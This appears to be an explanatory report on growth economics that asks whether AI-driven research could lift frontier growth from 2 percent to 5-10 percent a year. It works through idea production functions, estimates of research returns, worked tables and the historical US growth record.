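# Could AI-generated ideas lift economic growth from 2 percent to 5 to 10 percent a year?

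## What would growth of 5 to 10 percent a year mean?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. In the United States, income per person has risen steadily by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. Economists trace most of that rise to new ideas, such as better machines, medicines and ways of organising work. Until recently only people could come up with such ideas, but artificial intelligence (AI) may change that. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford growth economist Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects this to happen slowly. The question here is whether ideas from AI could raise growth in the richest economies to between 5 and 10 percent a year.

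### What the growth rate measures

Economic growth is usually measured as the rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. GDP also equals the country's total income, because whatever buyers spend on goods and services becomes somebody's earnings. Statisticians can therefore calculate it by adding up spending, income or production, as Our World in Data's *Annual growth of GDP per capita* explains. Real GDP removes inflation by valuing each year's output at constant prices. All the growth rates below are real.

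A country's GDP can grow because more people live there, so output per person is the better measure of living standards. In 1961, for example, US GDP grew by 2.3 percent but output per person grew by only 0.6 percent, according to the World Bank data in StatisticsTimes' *GDP Growth of United States* (2026).

The 2 percent figure is for US output per person. World GDP has grown faster, by about 3 percent a year since 1900, because population and average income both rose, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at similar rates of 3.5 percent in 2025, 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, and total US growth at 2.3 percent in all three years, according to Gulf News' *World economy near its breaking point, IMF cautions* (2026). With the US population growing by roughly half a percent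 a year, that leaves a little under 2 percent per person. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecasts slightly higher growth for 2026, at 2.5 percent for the United States and 3.2 percent for the world, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026).

Headlines sometimes report much higher numbers. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but as The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) points out, that is how much it would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Output rose by 1.1 percent in the quarter itself. The annual rates for the previous three quarters were 0.5, 2.5 and 2.2 percent, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP Price Index* (2026), so the average for the four quarters is about 2.4 percent.

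Output per person can rise because workers have more equipment, or because the economy produces more with the same workers and equipment. Economists call the second source growth in total factor productivity (TFP). They can't observe it directly, so they calculate it as the growth in output that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3 percent, hours of work by 1 percent and the stock of capital (buildings, machines, software) by 3 percent. Economists weight labour and capital by their shares of income. If those shares are two-thirds and one-third, labour accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the growth and capital for 1 point. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

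That remainder includes new ideas, but also other factors. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) allows for changes in how well an economy allocates its resources, which can change TFP even when nobody invents anything.

A more productive economy also invests more, so over long periods capital tends to grow about as fast as output. With the weights in the example above, each percentage point of TFP growth then supports about 1.5 points of growth in output per person. Growth of 2 percent a year in output per person therefore requires TFP growth of about 1.3 percent a year. Growth of 5 percent would require about 3.3 percent, and growth of 10 percent would require about 6.7 percent.

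### Compounding

Each year's growth builds on the last, so differences that look small in a single year become very large within a working life.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 7 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 700 |

An income of $80,000 that grows in line with output per person would reach about $131,000 after 25 years at 2 percent growth, $271,000 at 5 percent and $867,000 at 10 percent, in today's prices. These are averages, and GDP growth doesn't measure how the money is distributed. At 2 percent, income grows nearly twentyfold in 150 years. The same rise would take about 61 years at 5 percent and 31 years at 10 percent.

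Growth of 5 to 10 percent a year is well above what the official outlooks expect for the United States or the world, but far below what some writers on AI have in mind. Davidson, writing for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as 30 percent a year for the world economy, ten times the present rate. He illustrated this with electrification, which took Britain and the United States about 70 years, from roughly 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. If the same 70 years are scaled to growth per person of 5 percent instead of 2, electrification takes 28 years, and at 10 percent it takes 14. That pace would be hectic, but people could still experience the changes as separate events.

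"Explosive" growth can also mean growth whose rate keeps rising, whatever its level today. Steady growth of 10 percent would not be explosive in this sense. But an economy on its way from 2 percent to 30 would have to pass through 5 and 10, and a few years at 7 percent would not show whether the rate was going to settle or keep rising. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) assumed for a thought experiment that AI with general human-level abilities would bring growth of 10 percent a year if nothing went wrong. He used the number to weigh that benefit against the risk of catastrophe, not as a forecast.

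### One-time gains and lasting ones

Growth can also reach 5 to 10 percent for some years without any change in the long-run rate. Suppose AI makes the economy 50 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been, and the gain arrives evenly over ten years. That adds about 4 percentage points to growth each year, since 4 percent a year compounds to roughly 50 percent over ten years. Added to the usual 2 percent, this makes the economy grow by about 6 percent a year for a decade. In the eleventh year growth returns to 2 percent, but people remain permanently 50 percent richer than they would have been.

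Economists call this a level effect, whereas a growth effect is a lasting change in the yearly growth rate. After ten years, the economy in the example with the one-time gain is ahead of one that has moved to steady 5 percent growth. The steady grower catches up after about 14 years, and after 50 years its output has multiplied by 11.5, compared with 4 for the other. During the first decade, it would be hard to tell the two apart from growth figures alone.

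Many of the gains people expect from AI are level effects, and some are smaller than intuition suggests. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's essay, relays one of his illustrative calculations. In it, AI takes over all cognitive labour, which makes up about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. That would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth if it happened over ten years, or about 0.9 points over twenty, so growth that started at 2 percent would stay below 5 percent. However, the calculation covers only AI doing existing work, not discoveries the AI might make.

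The boom in AI investment is a separate source of growth. A data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not it ever makes anybody more productive. The IMF credits AI investment with holding up growth in 2026, but says it "remains to be seen" whether the surge in demand will lead to faster productivity growth (do Rosario, 2026, *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*).

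A growth effect requires a continuing stream of inventions, because any single invention has only a level effect. A better battery, for example, raises output once, as firms adopt it, and then the gain is complete. Two percent growth over 150 years came from a long succession of such gains, with new ones arriving as the old ones ran out. A single burst of discoveries would therefore not be enough to keep growth at 5 percent, since new improvements would have to raise output two and a half times as fast as before, year after year.

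### Catch-up growth

Countries have grown this fast before. Japan's GDP rose by 9 to 10 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. South Korea's grew about 8 percent a year for about three decades from the 1960s, and China's grew close to 10 percent a year for three decades after its reforms of 1978. Population growth accounts for a percentage point or two of these rates, but without it they are still within or near the range of 5 to 10 percent.

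All three grew fast because they began far behind the richest countries. They could import machines, methods and product designs that others had spent decades developing, and move millions of people from farms into factories that used them. Economists call this catch-up growth, and it slows as the gap closes. The IMF expects Japan to grow by 0.7 percent in 2026. China is slowing from 5 percent in 2025 to a forecast 4 percent in 2027, while India, which is much poorer and has more left to adopt, is growing at about 7 percent, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026).

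Frontier growth is growth of output per person in the richest economies, which have no such store of foreign ideas to draw on. None of them has sustained 5 percent a year. Output per person in the United States grew by 5.1 percent in 1965 and 5.3 percent in 1966, according to StatisticsTimes, but growth then slowed. Even world GDP growth, which includes catch-up by poorer countries, has not exceeded 6.6 percent in any year since 1961, according to Trading Economics' *Full Year GDP Growth*.

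The Asian cases are still evidence that a large society can build, retrain and reorganise fast enough to grow by nearly 10 percent a year for decades, at least when it knows what to build. A frontier economy has to find that out first, and AI might speed up that step. The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence against faster growth when we look further back in history. Davidson cites estimates that ten thousand years ago the world economy took about 3,000 years to double, though data that old are very uncertain. Anyone who had extrapolated from that record would have ruled out the 2 percent growth that now seems normal.

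### Tasks that depend on one another

Economists divide work into tasks, which are units of work that either a person or a machine can perform. AI takes over some tasks and leaves others, so its effect on total output depends on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. This is the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma).

If a restaurant's kitchen cooked ten times as fast but the number of waiters stayed the same, the restaurant could not serve ten times as many dinners. The owner could put out a buffet so that guests fetch part of the meal themselves, but staff would still have to seat people, clear the tables and take the money. A takeaway might come much closer to ten times as many, because food can replace most of the service.

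Jones and Tonetti use the standard formula for this. For two tasks of equal weight, cooking C and service S, output is

Y = (½C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½S^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If C, S and Y all start at 1 and σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 2/(1/C + 1/S). Ten times the cooking raises output to 1.8, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and no amount of cooking raises it above 2. With σ at 2, ten times the cooking would raise output to 4.3, a hundred times would raise it to 30, and there would be no ceiling.

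If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below the dividing line of 1, every task is essential, and a task that improves slowly (a weak link) limits total output however fast the others improve. Jones and Tonetti set σ well below 1 for the economy as a whole. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is over whether they are right and how many essential tasks machines will be unable to do. The same problem arises within research, where a laboratory may have a thousand hypotheses and only one machine to test them on.

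### The question as a chain

In his 2025 lecture, Jones presented the standard account of growth as a short chain in which people find ideas and ideas raise income per person. Ideas can do this on a large scale because any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. If AI systems can find ideas too, they raise research input, which is the total effort from people, AI systems and equipment that goes into producing ideas. That research yields ideas, and the ideas raise output.

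A large increase in research may have a much smaller effect on growth. Ten times the research input may not produce ten times the ideas, and putting a good idea to use may take years if it requires a new factory, a permit or customers. For frontier growth to reach 5 percent a year, AI-generated ideas would have to raise TFP growth from about 1.3 percent a year to about 3.3 percent, and keep it there after the first easy gains are gone.

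## Why do ideas drive growth, and how much research would faster growth take?

Investment in machines, buildings and software makes workers more productive, but investment alone could not keep growth at 5 percent a year, or even at 2. Heavy investment speeds up growth only for a time, because each addition to capital raises output by less than the one before.

### Why capital alone is not enough

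The standard account of this comes from a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In a simple version, output per worker, y, depends on capital per worker, k:

y = k^(1/3)

The exponent of one-third is roughly capital's share of income. A worker with 1 unit of capital produces 1 unit of output a year, a worker with 8 units produces 2, and a worker with 27 units produces 3. A worker who already has a good computer gains a little from a second one and almost nothing from a fifth.

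Equipment also wears out, and an economy with more of it has to spend more on replacements. Suppose 5 percent of capital wears out each year and the economy invests 20 percent of its output. When each worker has 8 units of capital and produces 2 units of output, investment per worker is 0.4 units, the same amount that wears out. All the investment goes into replacing old equipment, so growth stops.

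If the country then doubles its investment to 40 percent of output, capital at first grows by 5 percent a year and output by about 1.7 percent. Growth slows as more investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and it stops again when output per worker reaches about 2.8, which is 41 percent more than before. The permanent doubling of investment has a level effect, meaning that it raises output per worker but not the long-run growth rate.

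Solow's model produces lasting growth only by assuming that technology improves without anyone working on it, as Jones (2019) points out in *Paul Romer*. Capital runs into diminishing returns because the number of machines grows while the number of workers stays the same. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, that limit would disappear, and Trammell and Korinek (2023) show in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that capital could then drive growth on its own. But that growth would come from automating work and would not depend on new ideas.

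### Romer's replication argument

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained how lasting growth can come from a difference between ideas and other inputs to production. When one person is using a hammer or an hour of a surgeon's time, nobody else can use it, so economists call these goods rival. Ideas are nonrival because everyone can use them at once.

One of Romer's favourite examples, according to Jones, is oral rehydration therapy. Parents used to withhold fluids from children with diarrhoea, and millions of children died of dehydration. Water with a little salt, sugar and a few cheap minerals, in the right proportions, prevents such deaths. Each packet of salts can treat only one child, but any number of people can use the recipe at the same time.

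The consequences for growth follow from a thought experiment. To double its output, a computer maker can build an identical factory across the street and staff it with equally skilled workers. It needs twice the buildings, machines, materials and people, but it doesn't need to invent the computer again. Doubling the rival inputs therefore doubles output with ideas unchanged. If the company has better ideas as well, output more than doubles. With X for all the rival inputs and A for the stock of ideas:

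F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)

Economists describe the top line as constant returns to scale and the bottom line as increasing returns.

Romer illustrated this with the hard disks of the time. A company spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk, and makes 100,000 of them a year in a $10 million factory with 100 workers. A second factory with another 100 workers raises this to 200,000. With 20,000 hours of design work, the engineers could have designed a 30-megabyte disk that the same factories and workers could make. Doubling every input, including design time, would then have tripled the total storage produced, because the company would be making twice as many disks, each holding 50 percent more.

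Increasing returns raise living standards because people have to divide up capital but can all use the same ideas. If 1,000 workers have 1,000 laptops and the workforce doubles, the economy needs another 1,000 laptops to keep one for each worker. But once someone has written a spreadsheet program, any number of office workers can use it. Output per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the *total* stock of ideas, so growth in that stock can make everyone richer.

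A person's skills are rival, even though they are a kind of knowledge. Romer's example is the ability to add, which is tied to a body that can't be in two places at once. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when the person dies. AI partly removes this limit because a developer can copy the software that holds a system's skills as cheaply as any other design. Each running copy still needs hardware, which is rival.

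New ideas cost money to develop, even if they cost little to reuse. A disk maker that charged only the cost of labour and equipment would never recover its design costs. In Romer's model, patents let inventors charge more than that, and the expected profit gives them a reason to fund research. But other inventors can still study a patented product and use what they learn in their own work. A new idea therefore raises output directly and adds to the knowledge that later researchers build on.

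### The idea production function

If output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, lasting growth requires that stock to keep growing. Economists describe how research adds to it with an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = νR^λ A^φ

- **A** is the stock of ideas. Nobody can count ideas in a meaningful way, so economists measure A by its effect on output. Here, 1 percent more A means 1 percent more output per person once capital has adjusted.
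- **dA/dt** is the flow of new ideas, or how much A increases per year.
- **R** is research input.
- **ν** (nu) is a constant for the general productivity of research.
- **λ** (lambda) is the effect of doing more research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the research yields twice the flow of ideas. If λ is below 1, it yields less than twice as much, because some teams duplicate each other's work.
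- **φ** (phi) is the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones. Above zero, old ideas make new ones easier to find. Below zero, they make new ones harder to find, as when miners have already taken the ore near the surface.

To get the growth rate of ideas, g, divide both sides by A:

g = νR^λ / A^(1−φ)

For growth to be steady, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research input, and the bottom at (1−φ) times g. Setting them equal gives

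g = γ × growth rate of research input, where γ = λ/(1−φ)

The ratio γ (gamma) measures the returns to research. If γ is 0.35, 1 percent more research input raises the stock of ideas by 0.35 percent in the long run. As long as φ is below 1, a research sector of constant size, however large, cannot sustain a constant growth rate, because the new ideas it produces are a shrinking percentage of the existing stock. Lasting growth requires research input to keep growing. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth.

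Romer's own equation had both λ and φ equal to 1, so A drops out of the fraction and growth is νR. Doubling research would therefore double the growth rate permanently. To raise growth from 2 percent to 5, a country would need two and a half times as much research, and for 10 percent it would need five times as much. Research would not have to increase again to keep growth at the higher rate.

Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He wrote that only evidence could show whether research opportunities were running out, and he saw no sign of this in recent history. The assumption also made the mathematics easier.

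Jones challenged the assumption in 1995 with aggregate data. Research had been growing exponentially for decades, while productivity growth had stayed roughly stable. If φ were 1, growth should have sped up enormously. A value below 1 fits the data better, because rising research effort can then offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. A value below 1 also changes what extra research can achieve. If research input suddenly doubled, over and above its usual growth, with λ at 1, growth in Romer's model would rise from 2 percent to 4 and stay there (a growth effect). In Jones's model with γ at 0.35, growth would also jump to 4 percent but then drift back to 2, leaving the stock of ideas about 27 percent larger than it would have been (a level effect).

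Other theories try to explain why growth stayed steady without assuming that ideas get harder to find. In some versions that Trammell and Korinek review, experiments have to be done one after another, so extra researchers hardly help and the growth rate has a ceiling. In others, faster innovation makes each new product obsolete sooner, so investors have less reason to pay for research. Neither version supports Romer's optimistic calculation, and both could make a surge of AI research less useful than it would be in Jones's model.

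Growth can be uneven even when φ is below 1. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which some knowledge becomes obsolete each year. If existing ideas hinder new ones strongly enough, a burst of discovery can make further progress so difficult that new ideas no longer replace the obsolete ones. The stock of ideas then shrinks, discovery becomes easier again, and the economy alternates between good and bad periods for innovation. A richer economy can spend more on research, which works against these swings. The parameter values behind the model's more complex cycles are a theoretical stress test, not estimates for any real economy.

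### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on the size of φ comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms, including computer chips, farming and medicine. It measures effort by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by researchers' wages, so that rising salaries don't look like rising effort. Research productivity is the growth rate of productivity divided by this number. If 1,000 researchers once kept an industry's productivity growing at 2 percent a year and it now takes 4,000, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters.

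In Romer's model, research productivity should stay constant. But Bloom and colleagues found it falling in every area they studied, typically by about 5 percent a year, according to Jones.

Their most famous case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is roughly 35 percent growth a year, and it hardly slowed for decades. But sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s, an increase of just under 7 percent a year. In his 2025 lecture, Jones compared this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

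Chip research has become much harder, but its returns have still been far higher than those of research in the economy as a whole. Research effort grew about a fifth as fast as chip density, so γ for chips is about 5, and each doubling of density took only about 14 percent more research than the one before.

Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide estimate of 1−φ is about 3.1, which means that research productivity fell by 3.1 percent for every 1 percent rise in TFP. This figure counts researchers and measures ideas by TFP. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, convert it to the units used here, with research input measured by what it costs in constant prices. They do so in two steps:

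1. In their model, ideas make labour more productive and labour earns 60 percent of income, so 1 percent more ideas raises TFP by only 0.6 percent. Multiplying 3.1 by 0.6 gives 1.86.
2. Better ideas also raise wages, including those of researchers. With 1 percent more ideas, the same researchers cost 1 percent more, which adds 1 and brings the total to 2.86.

With λ set to 1, γ is 1/2.86, or about 0.35. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, it then takes roughly seven times as much research to keep growth at the same rate.

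A review of the debate published by the OECD found considerable agreement that constant research effort doesn't produce constant proportional gains. The disagreement is mostly about what this means. One objection, from a comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, is that proportional gains may be the wrong benchmark. If engineers added the same number of transistors to a chip every year, Bloom and colleagues' method would show their productivity falling, even though they achieved as much as ever. That is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it makes little difference to calculations of growth, because 5 percent a year is itself a proportional gain.

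Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the interpretation more directly. The method infers research productivity from productivity growth and the number of researchers, so other causes of slow growth can distort the result. For example, if firms became slower to adopt good ideas, measured research productivity would fall even with laboratories finding as many ideas as before. Using AI to do more research might then do little for growth until adoption improved.

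Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Trammell and Korinek, argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research. If so, the number of researchers overstates how much research effort has grown, and ideas have not become harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies. Correcting for this raises γ from about one-third to about 0.6. The correction may matter particularly for AI, because a developer can run many copies of its best system instead of adding worse ones.

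The estimate for chips may be too high for a different reason. Chip makers could draw on advances in other fields, such as materials and optics, but the number of chip researchers doesn't include the people who made those advances.

### How much research would 5 or 10 percent growth take?

Dividing the desired growth rate by γ gives the required growth in research input. With γ at 0.35:

| Growth of ideas and output per person | Required growth of research input | Research input doubles about every |
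|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 6% a year | 12 years |
| 5% a year | 14% a year | 5 years |
| 10% a year | 29% a year | 2.5 years |

So even 2 percent growth requires research input to double about every 12 years. If research input grew 14 percent a year, it would be around 30 times its present size after 25 years. At 29 percent a year, it would be many hundreds of times its present size.

Korinek and colleagues put US research spending at 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024. Without AI, if the country sustained 5 percent growth only by raising that share, research would take up the entire economy within about four decades. For 10 percent growth, it would take about two decades. Ordinary growth also depends on a rising share, and they assume that the share rises by 2.8 percent a year even without AI. If it stopped rising, growth of output per person in their model would eventually fall to about 0.2 percent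 a year.

AI can get around this limit if it increases the amount of useful research each dollar buys. Ten times as much useful research from the same budget counts as ten times the research input. To sustain 5 percent growth, though, AI would have to keep increasing the useful research per dollar year after year.

The table describes an economy that has already settled at its new growth rate. Getting there takes time if research input only starts growing faster. If growth in research input rose overnight from 6 percent to 14 percent a year, idea growth would take about six years to climb from 2 percent to 3 percent, and a total of about twelve to reach 4 percent. For idea growth to reach 5 percent immediately, with λ at 1, research input would have to jump to two and a half times its present level and then grow by 14 percent a year.

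### A one-time tenfold jump

Suppose instead that AI multiplies research input by ten overnight, and that research input then grows at its old rate of about 6 percent a year. With λ equal to 1, ten times the research produces new ideas ten times as fast, so idea growth rises from 2 percent a year to 20 percent.

It can't stay there, because the stock of ideas is now growing much faster than usual and the next ideas become harder to find much sooner. Solving the idea production function for this case gives a growth rate, t years after the jump, of

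g = 20 / (10 − 9e^(−0.057t)) percent

| Years after the jump | Growth of ideas per year | Stock of ideas compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | same |
| 2 | 10% | 1.3 times |
| 7 | 5% | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 2.8% | 2.0 times |
| 50 | 2.1% | 2.2 times |

Idea growth falls below 10 percent after about two years and below 5 percent after about seven. It eventually returns to 2 percent, and the stock of ideas is then about 2.2 times (10^0.35) as large as it would have been without the jump.

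This is only a level effect, but a very large one. After 20 years the economy has about three times as many ideas as it started with, compared with one and a half times on the old path. An economy starting from the same level and growing at a steady 5 percent would take roughly 25 years to catch up. Someone looking only at average growth over the first 20 years would conclude that growth had reached 5 percent, although the actual rate would be below 3 percent by the end.

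An overnight jump is unrealistic, and a gradual increase would spread out the gains. If the same tenfold increase took ten years, idea growth would pass 5 percent in about the fifth year, peak at about 8 percent in the tenth, and fall back below 5 percent around the fourteenth. The long-run gain would again be 2.2 times. Output would probably follow after a further delay, because firms would need time to put the new ideas to use.

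Smaller increases in research have very little effect within a few years. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, AI makes GDP 32 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, almost entirely by doing existing work. The model assumes that research takes the same share of GDP in any given year with or without AI, so research input is also 32 percent higher. This would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but the gain by 2030 is only 0.6 percent. Korinek and colleagues consider their innovation figures a likely lower bound, partly because the model leaves out some ways research could speed up automation. The model also ties research input to the size of the economy, whereas the tenfold example assumes AI multiplies research directly.

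### How the answer depends on γ

The required research depends heavily on γ, and so does the length of the boom after a tenfold jump. The table again assumes that λ is 1 and that growth was 2 percent before the jump.

| γ | Where such a value comes from | Research growth needed for 5% / 10% growth | Years above 5% after a tenfold jump | Long-run gain in ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Whole economy | 14% / 29% | 7 | 2.2 times |
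| 0.6 | Whole economy, corrected for researcher quality | 8% / 17% | 12 | 4 times |
| 1 | Data on individual firms | 5% / 10% | 20 | 10 times |
| 5 | Computer chips | 1% / 2% | about 100 | 100,000 times |

These estimates measure research and ideas in slightly different ways, so the comparison is rough. Still, raising γ from 0.35 to 0.6 cuts the research growth needed for 5 percent economic growth from 14 percent a year to about 8 percent, which is not far above what 2 percent economic growth requires when γ is 0.35. If γ were as high as 1, sustaining 5 percent economic growth would look much less demanding.

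The chips row covers one fast-moving technology and is a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Transistor density is only one feature of one kind of product, and an economy whose chips improve 100,000-fold still needs other goods and services, such as housing and nursing.

Two economies with the same γ can also respond to a jump in research at different speeds. Because γ is the ratio of λ to 1−φ, the same value can arise when research runs well in parallel but quickly gets harder, or when it runs poorly in parallel but gets harder slowly. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues' data can't separate these cases. If λ were 0.5 and γ still 0.35, a tenfold jump in research would raise idea growth to only about 6 percent, and growth would drop below 5 percent within five years. The stock of ideas would still end up 2.2 times as large, but it would take longer to get there.

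All of this assumes that γ stays constant as the stock of ideas grows, and Jones sees no obvious reason why it should. He compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins may lie between poor ones and the diamonds may eventually run out. The uncertainty is greater at high growth rates because they use up ideas faster. The economy would make as much progress in 25 years at 10 percent growth as in 120 years at 2 percent, so researchers would soon be working on problems well beyond the range of the data behind any of these estimates.

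## What does 150 years of steady US growth tell us?

The calculations so far start from growth of 2 percent a year. US output per person has grown at close to that rate since about 1870, a period that includes electrification, the car, antibiotics, the computer and the internet. If none of those inventions raised the rate, perhaps AI won't either.

### The record

US output per person grew by an average of 2.03 percent a year between 1870 and 2007, according to *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014). Growth averaged 1.76 percent before 1929 and 2.23 percent afterwards, though part of that difference comes from changes in how statisticians measure prices and output. Output per person fell by more than a quarter in four years during the Great Depression, but it was back on its old trend by the early 1940s. The fastest long stretch of growth was from 1950 to 1973, at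 2.5 percent a year. Growth then slowed to 1.82 percent until 1995.

Productivity growth picked up again around 1995, as firms bought computers and connected them to the internet. Output per hour grew nearly 3 percent a year for about a decade, roughly twice as fast as in the two decades before. In the 2010s it grew only about 1.5 percent a year, according to Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, finds a similar slowdown in TFP growth, from 1.1 percent a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6 percent a year between 2003 and 2022.

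These swings are small compared with a move to 5 percent. The 23 years of 2.5 percent growth after 1950 left Americans about 12 percent richer than 2 percent growth would have. Growth of 5 percent would have left them almost twice as rich as growth of 2 percent. No technology since 1870 has had an effect nearly that large.

Other countries have grown less steadily than the United States, which happened to stay at the frontier. Britain was substantially richer than the United States early in the twentieth century but poorer by 1929. Japan's output per person reached 86 percent of the US level in 1995 and then fell back to 75 percent, and Fernald and Jones find this hard to explain with standard theory.

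### The argument for 2 percent

Economists call electricity, the combustion engine and the computer general-purpose technologies, because they have uses throughout the economy. The argument from history has three steps:

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies transformed the economy but did not raise its long-run growth rate.
2. AI is another general-purpose technology.
3. Growth with AI will therefore probably stay at about 2 percent.

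In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones gave the usual explanation for steady growth. Each technology runs into diminishing returns and ideas get harder to find, so the economy needs another big invention every few decades just to keep growing at the same rate. On this view, AI might be the next such invention and keep growth at 2 percent for another 50 years.

Computers are the hardest case to explain for anyone who expects growth above 2 percent. A desktop now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Conversable Economist asks whether anyone who had known this in 1970 would have predicted that growth would stay at 2 percent.

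### Did earlier technologies leave growth unchanged?

Syverson (2026) writes that past general-purpose technologies did speed up productivity growth. The surge of 1995 to 2005 is a good example. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) favours a theory of long waves, in which growth rises while firms put a technology to use and falls once they have exhausted it. ITIF uses this theory to explain why growth in output per hour slowed from 2.3 percent a year between 1947 and 2007 to 1.6 percent since.

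Temporary bursts like these are compatible with a flat trend over 150 years, provided each one fades before the next begins. Technology has therefore raised growth in some decades without raising the long-run average. If AI repeated the surge of 1995 to 2005, it would add about 1.5 percentage points to growth for ten years. That would leave the economy larger than it would otherwise have been, but growth would still peak at around 3.5 percent.

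The flat trend also doesn't show that electricity or the computer contributed little, because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without them. If growth would otherwise have fallen to 1 percent, electricity was adding a percentage point a year while total growth stayed at 2 percent. AI could contribute as much, and whether it raised growth above 2 percent would depend on what happened to the other sources of growth.

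There is also no accepted theory in which growth has to be 2 percent, or even constant. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reviewed the models that try to explain steady growth from within the economy. Most of them produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and growth keeps accelerating if the value is slightly higher or falls toward zero if it is slightly lower. One exception is a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms keep entering the market and spread research more thinly, at just the rate that holds growth steady. But in that model the number of firms grows faster than the population, which is hard to reconcile with the growing concentration of many markets. After the review, Davidson was more inclined to think that the steady period is a passing phase.

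### Is AI like the earlier technologies?

Baily and Kane (2026) ask whether AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is widely adopted, keeps improving and leads to a stream of further inventions. They also ask whether it is an "invention in the method of invention", meaning one that makes research itself more efficient. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is both, and they expect it to raise growth in output per hour.

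But microscopes, computers and DNA sequencing machines also made researchers more productive, and growth stayed at about 2 percent, so being useful in research doesn't by itself set AI apart.

AI would differ from electricity and computers if it could replace researchers as well as equip them. A better microscope doesn't increase the number of biologists, which cannot outgrow the population forever. If an AI system can carry out a research project from start to finish, the number of projects depends on how many chips people can build and power. No earlier technology removed the need for more people, so the historical pattern is weak evidence of what would happen if one did. If AI still needs a person at every important step, the comparison with earlier technologies is much stronger.

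### Where the 2 percent came from

Over the past 75 years, the US has had to put in more and more to keep growing at 2 percent a year, which is a reason to doubt the argument from history that 2 percent is the economy's natural pace. Economists measure this by dividing growth among its sources, a method called growth accounting.

Fernald and Jones write output per hour as the product of capital relative to output, workers' skills and the stock of ideas, so the growth rates of these three add up to the growth rate of output per hour. They then split the growth of ideas in two, because research input can rise when there are more workers or when a larger share of them do research. From 1950 to 2007, research input in the advanced countries grew by 4.2 percent a year and the stock of ideas by 1.6 percent. The ratio of the second to the first, 0.38, is their estimate of γ, the returns to research.

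Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, repeats the exercise for output per person and adds two factors, the rising share of the population in work and the better use of talent. The table shows Fernald and Jones's results in the middle column and those from Jones (2022) in the last, in percentage points of growth a year.

| Source of growth | Output per hour, 1950–2007 | Output per person since the 1950s |
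|---|---|---|
| More schooling and skill | 0.4 (20%) | 0.5 (25%) |
| Larger share of the population in work | not applicable | 0.2 (10%) |
| Better use of talent | not separated | 0.3 (15%) |
| Larger share of workers in research | 1.2 (58%) | 0.7 (35%) |
| More people | 0.4 (21%) | 0.3 (15%) |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Capital contributes nothing in either column because it has grown about as fast as output.

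The gain from better use of talent comes mainly from falling discrimination. Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the US Supreme Court, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952, and the only private-sector job she could get was as a legal secretary. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010.

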